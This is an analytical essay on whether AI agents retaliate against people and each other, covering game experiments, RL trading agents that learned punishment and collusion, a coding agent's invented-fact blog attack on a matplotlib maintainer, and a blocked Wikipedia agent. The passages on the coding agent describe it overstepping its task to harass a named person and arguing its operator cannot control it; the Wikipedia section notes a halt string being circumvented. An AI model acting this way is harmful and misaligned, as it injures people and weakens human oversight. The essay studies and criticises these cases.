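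These results are discouraging for an agent that needs others to believe its threats. Suppose the customer in the deposit example is an agent that carries out 43.4% of what it announces, the average implied by the one-round experiment. A supplier who keeps the $500 deposit then expects to lose $434 (43.4% of $1,000), which is less than the deposit, so the supplier keeps it. Neither experiment included threats, so the true figure for them could be higher or lower. But in both, many models dropped an announced action when another had a higher payoff, and a lawsuit that costs $800 and recovers nothing is the sort of action they would drop.

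Agents' behavior also varies between games, so an agent's record in one kind of dealing is a poor guide to how it will act in another. When Shi and colleagues mixed models in one group, some treated announcements as binding and others did not, and the resulting gaps in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. A warning that deters one model may therefore have no effect on another. An agent that wants to deter others probably needs something firmer than a statement, such as a bond that it forfeits if it backs down, or instructions that others can inspect.

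### Punishment that trading agents learned

The clearest case of artificial agents deterring each other involves trading programs, not language models. In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) trained pairs of trading agents from scratch by reinforcement learning, so the agents learned by trial and error to earn more reward. Each agent had to sell 100 units of the same asset over ten steps. Sales lowered the price for both, so the pair did best by selling slowly and steadily, but each agent could earn more for itself by selling early, before the other had lowered the price. The agents could not communicate, and each saw only the price and its own trades.

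All ten pairs learned to sell more slowly at the start than competing traders would, and all earned more as a result. To find out what sustained this behavior, Koulouris and Campajola forced one agent to make a different first trade, which would have been profitable if the other had carried on as usual. The other agent responded by selling faster over the next four steps, which lowered the price while the first agent still had units to sell. In all 10,000 test cases, the first agent lost more from this response than it had gained by deviating.

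Punishing cost the agent almost nothing compared with not responding, but other selling plans would have earned it more while hurting the deviator less. The agent had therefore learned to punish more than was in its immediate interest. Such deviations became more common early in training and then declined, but the agents still punished them when they occurred. By the end there was little punishment to observe because the agents seldom deviated.

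This deterrence succeeds, but at the expense of whoever buys the asset, since the sellers' extra earnings come from them. The study did not measure buyers' losses. In a simpler, invented example, two shops sell the same part for $12 when competition would bring the price down to $10. If one shop cuts its price, the other undercuts it until the first gives up. Neither shop then dares to offer the discounts its customers want, and 1,000 customers who each buy one part pay $2,000 too much in total. Calvano and colleagues found in 2020 that simple pricing programs can learn this kind of temporary retaliation by themselves.

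A designer might therefore create a cartel unintentionally, just by telling each agent to earn as much as possible. Koulouris and Campajola mention a training method by Sivachandran and Paleja that penalizes retaliation and has reduced collusion in simulated markets. The method would presumably also weaken an agent's defenses against real cheating, since the agent learns to respond to a rival's move whether or not that move is wrong.

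The trading agents had unusually good conditions for deterrence. Koulouris and Campajola removed almost all random movement from the price, so any unexpected fall had to come from the other agent. In a real market, prices fall for many reasons, so agents with the same policy would sometimes punish a rival that had done nothing. The experiment also tested only two agents and one type of deviation.

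### What the games leave out

In all these experiments, the language models played only for points or imaginary territory, and a model may well treat an invented war as fiction. GPT-5.2's readiness to use nuclear weapons against a fictional country is weak evidence about what it would do with a customer's money. Good behavior in a game is equally weak evidence that a model will behave well when its owner could lose something.

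The tests were also short. The contracts ran for 11 weeks, the promise games for ten rounds and the longest crisis for 40 turns, and in the crisis simulation most older events faded from the record the models saw. No agent carried a reputation from one opponent to the next, so these games, like the experiments on human punishment, could not show whether retaliation deters onlookers. Researchers could test this by having an agent deal with 50 partners in turn, letting later partners read how it treated earlier ones, and varying whether it retaliates.

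Finally, the agents in most of these games either had one known opponent or, in Teo's experiment, could not tell who had punished them. Agents at work usually fall between these cases, because they deal with accounts and names that people can change, share or fake. A cheat can therefore return under a new name and escape the reputation that retaliation was meant to create. Retaliation is easiest against someone who cannot switch identities, such as the maintainer whom a coding agent attacked for rejecting its work.

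## The coding agent that attacked a maintainer who rejected its work

Scott Shambaugh works in public under his own name, so he could not switch identities when an AI agent retaliated against him in February 2026. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that users download about 130 million times a month. Maintainers decide which changes to accept from outsiders. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of four posts about the incident, Shambaugh writes that coding agents had brought a surge of poor contributions. The project had therefore begun to require contributions to involve a human who could show that they understood the code.

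### An offer of code, an attack and an apology

The agent, MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give a language model a personality and leave it to work across the internet with little supervision. It proposed a change to matplotlib that replaced one way of stacking columns of numbers with a faster one in three places. The agent measured a 36% reduction in running time, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

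The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the task was labeled "Good first issue," which marks work meant for beginners. Shambaugh had found the issue himself and says he spent longer describing it than he would have needed to fix it, so that a new contributor could learn from it. When he saw that the account belonged to an AI agent, he closed the request without reviewing the code. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worthwhile, so they would not have merged the change anyway.

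The agent searched Shambaugh's past contributions and the wider web, then published an article of about 1,100 words on its blog. The agent accused him of hypocrisy because matplotlib had accepted a 25% speedup from him but rejected the agent's 36% speedup. It also claimed he was insecure and afraid of competition, and it presented invented details as fact. It posted a link to the article on the closed request.

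In a log of the episode, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent listed the article under the heading "Counterattack" and gave "Fight back" as one of its lessons. It planned to watch whether Shambaugh "doubles down," consider appealing to the other maintainers, and document future incidents.

The agent apologized in a post titled *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, dated the same day as the attack. Longterm Wiki's copy of the post begins, "I crossed a line." The agent wrote that it should have asked for clarification instead of escalating. But it left the original article online and kept sending code to other projects.

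### The instruction file

An OpenClaw agent takes its personality from a text file called SOUL.md. MJ Rathbun's operator later published a version of its file, which Shambaugh reproduces. The file described the agent as a programming god and included instructions to have strong opinions, call things out and champion free speech. Another instruction, which began "Don't stand down," was not to let humans or other AIs bully or intimidate the agent when it was right, and to push back when necessary. Under a heading that introduced the only real rule, the file prohibited, in cruder words, being abusive or leaking private information, and allowed everything else.

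Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. Getting a model to misbehave usually takes elaborate tricks to get around its safety training, and this file contains none.

The file never told the agent to harm anyone, so it was not a commitment to retaliate. But it left the agent to decide what counted as bullying, and the AIs in Kokotajlo's example of a commitment race have the same weakness. The rule against abuse did not help once the agent had judged a routine closure to be discrimination, because an agent that believes it is resisting a bully can easily regard a personal attack as justified.

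The file also contained an invitation for the agent to rewrite it, as OpenClaw's standard version does. A policy doesn't bind an agent that can edit it at any time, and the quick apology suggests that this agent was not firmly committed to fighting back.

### Who decided on the attack

About a week after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine and rotated between models from several companies, so that no company could see everything it did. Their messages to it were typically five to ten words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me." They wrote that they had not ordered the attack or read it before it appeared. After the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it, "you should act more professional."

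According to Metodo Viral's *Autonomous agents and online harassment in the AI era*, whoever posted this statement had access to the agent's GitHub account but did not answer questions from *MIT Technology Review*.

Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person wrote it and there was no agent. The account's activity is evidence against the last possibility. Shambaugh found that the account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack came eight hours into that period. The research and the long posts also appeared faster than a person could have produced them. He did not rule the possibility out because nothing like this had happened before, and because an early study estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network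 for AI agents.

It is harder to tell whether the operator ordered the attack. The 59-hour run shows that a program was at work, but an operator could have interrupted it with a one-line instruction to hit back and left almost the same traces. There is better evidence that the agent acted on its own. It apologized and attacked nobody else, which would be odd behavior for a troll, and nobody had much reason to expect the article to become famous. The agent's behavior also fits its instruction file.

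On the other side, the operator could have invented the file. The operator also had the means to send messages during the run and waited six days after the attack to come forward. Someone created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading, which gives a possible motive, though Shambaugh suspects that unconnected opportunists created it. His 75% estimate seems a little high because so much of it rests on an anonymous person's word. Still, an operator who tells an agent to reply without asking makes an unsupervised attack quite likely.

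If the agent acted alone, it is unclear who wrote the instructions that led it to attack Shambaugh. Some lines in the instruction file have spelling mistakes like a person's, and others read like a model's prose. The operator did not know when "Don't stand down" was added. Shambaugh thinks the operator wrote part of the file and the agent added to it, in which case nobody chose the policy as a whole.

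### Retaliation that could not have deterred the decision

The agent lost nothing it already had when Shambaugh closed its request. He was applying a published matplotlib rule that the agent had not followed, but the agent treated his decision as an insult, much as men in honor cultures treat a rude remark as a challenge. By the standard of the agent's own apology, its retaliation was mistaken. It was also disproportionate, because the agent answered the rejection of a minor contribution with a lasting public attack on a named person's character.

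A policy can deter only people who know about it, and Shambaugh had no way to know about this one. The instruction file was private, and he knew of no earlier case of an agent attacking someone like this. His estimate of *p*, the chance of retaliation, would have been close to zero, so even a much more damaging attack could not have changed his decision.

If Shambaugh had known about the threat, it would have been closer to extortion than to deterrence. A maintainer who declines a contribution has not attacked the contributor, so making refusal painful is a way to win a concession rather than to prevent an attack. Shambaugh described the article as the agent's attempt to bully its way into the software. The argument for retaliation commitments would therefore not apply to this attack even if it had worked.

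Almost all the harm from the retaliation fell on people other than the agent. Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a public reply. About a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, usually where people had linked directly to its article. The news site Ars Technica then published a story about the dispute with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh, and had to retract it. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* describes the loss of privacy he suffered by going public as tremendous. The other maintainers also had to deal with the dispute, which was over a change they did not want.

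He was also unusually well prepared, because he already understood how such agents work and had removed his personal details from data brokers' lists. Someone who mistook the agent for an obsessive human might have feared for their own safety.

The attack cost the operator only some computing time. An agent that can write an attack so cheaply doesn't need the commitment device that threats usually need to be believable. Its owner also has little reason to prevent mistakes, because other people are harmed when the agent attacks the wrong target.

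### What other maintainers might do

Once the story had spread, other maintainers knew that rejecting an agent's code could bring a public attack, so their estimate of *p* was no longer zero. Even a small *p* could affect what they do. Suppose that reviewing a request properly takes one hour, closing it unread takes no time, and dealing with an attack takes 20 hours. If a review would keep the agent quiet, a volunteer saves time on average by reviewing the code whenever closing it unread carries more than a 5% chance of an attack.

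But a maintainer can also respond with a stricter rule, such as one excluding all unsupervised agents. Volunteers then don't have to decide personally whether to refuse an agent, and the rule commits the project to refusing, as Schelling's commitment devices do. An agent could still attack whoever applies the rule, but it would gain less by frightening someone who can't make exceptions.

The little evidence available suggests that projects responded to the attack with stricter rules. Amsterdam's *more CoC material to avoid matplotlib-style shenanigans* added to a small software project's code of conduct that participation "must remain human-directed and accountable." Its title shows that the change was a response to the incident. silx's *Policy on generative AI* forbids agents to submit code autonomously and bars AI from easy tasks, because those tasks are valuable for what a person learns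 by doing them. It does not mention the incident and follows a larger project's policy, so the attack may have had nothing to do with it.

Neither project shows how individual maintainers behave. Projects tighten their rules in public, but a volunteer who accepts doubtful code to avoid trouble is unlikely to say so. A better test would compare how often maintainers closed requests from known agents before and after February 11, allowing for changes in the quality of the code. Shambaugh has published a record of MJ Rathbun's activity on GitHub, and the comparison could start with the agent's later requests to other projects.

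If the main effect was stricter rules, much of the burden fell on people who run well-behaved agents. When feuding groups hold all of a person's relatives liable for what he does, the relatives can at least restrain him if he is hot-tempered, but the owner of one OpenClaw agent can't control a stranger's agent.

### Who answers for the agent

Shambaugh writes that whoever deploys an agent is in principle responsible for what it does, but he could not find out who had deployed this one. Nobody has to register to run OpenClaw, hundreds of thousands of personal computers have it, and no company can shut down the agents running on them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists both the operator and the underlying model as unidentified.

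The companies that supplied the models each saw only part of the agent's work. OpenClaw's developers distributed a standard file that lets an agent rewrite its own personality, so they bear some of the blame if the agent added the combative lines itself. Whichever account of events is correct, the operator bears the most blame, because they deployed the agent, told it not to consult them, and kept it running for six days after the attack.

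The agent itself took a different view in a comment that Shambaugh quotes, arguing that a boss can correct or dismiss a human subordinate, while an operator can do little to an autonomous agent except add a note to its instructions. This is wrong, because an operator can switch the agent off. Shambaugh asked this agent's operator to do so, and the account went quiet. Punishing the agent would achieve much less, since anyone can copy it or restart it under another name.

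Anonymity also leaves the operator with no reason to fear a lawsuit, a ban or a loss of reputation, however severe the penalty. Shambaugh wants laws that hold operators liable, make agents traceable to their owners and require platforms to enforce these rules. He found clues to the operator's location but kept them private to avoid starting a witch hunt.

matplotlib's rule was a modest step in the same direction. According to HIIG's *The AI agent that bit back*, an article from a German research institute, it requires a human contact who can take responsibility for the code. Had the agent complied, Shambaugh would have had someone to complain to.

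### A complaint from a blocked Wikipedia agent

A milder case followed in March 2026. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an agent that wrote Wikipedia articles until volunteer editors noticed the style of its prose. It admitted to being an AI, and they blocked it. One editor also posted a string of characters that makes Claude, the model behind the agent, stop responding. Editors tried the string again when they later questioned the agent, but it had no effect, apparently because the operator had changed the code. The agent then accused an editor of harassment and of using a slur for robots, and asked others to file a formal complaint on its behalf. The editors took away its last means of posting on the site.

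404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports that the agent moved to its own blog, where it complained that editors had asked whether it was "real enough" to have chosen its topics. It also warned other agents on Moltbook about the string.

This was retaliation only in a weak sense. The agent called the block fair, and Wikipedia lets its editors file conduct complaints. The operator was also easier to question. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) identifies him as Bryan Jacobs, a technology executive, who said that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience. The complaint won the agent no concession. On March 20 Wikipedia adopted a general ban on articles generated by language models, although editors had been debating the threat from agents since mid-February.

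Another suspected agent, which editors reported on March 19, ignored warnings but then went quiet. Agents like that attract little attention, so the famous cases probably make retaliation look more common than it is. But a private threat might never become public. On November 14, nine months after the attack on Shambaugh, Matias (2026) was still asking whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment. A maintainer who wants to estimate *p* therefore has a few well-publicized stories but no count of the agents that accepted a refusal.
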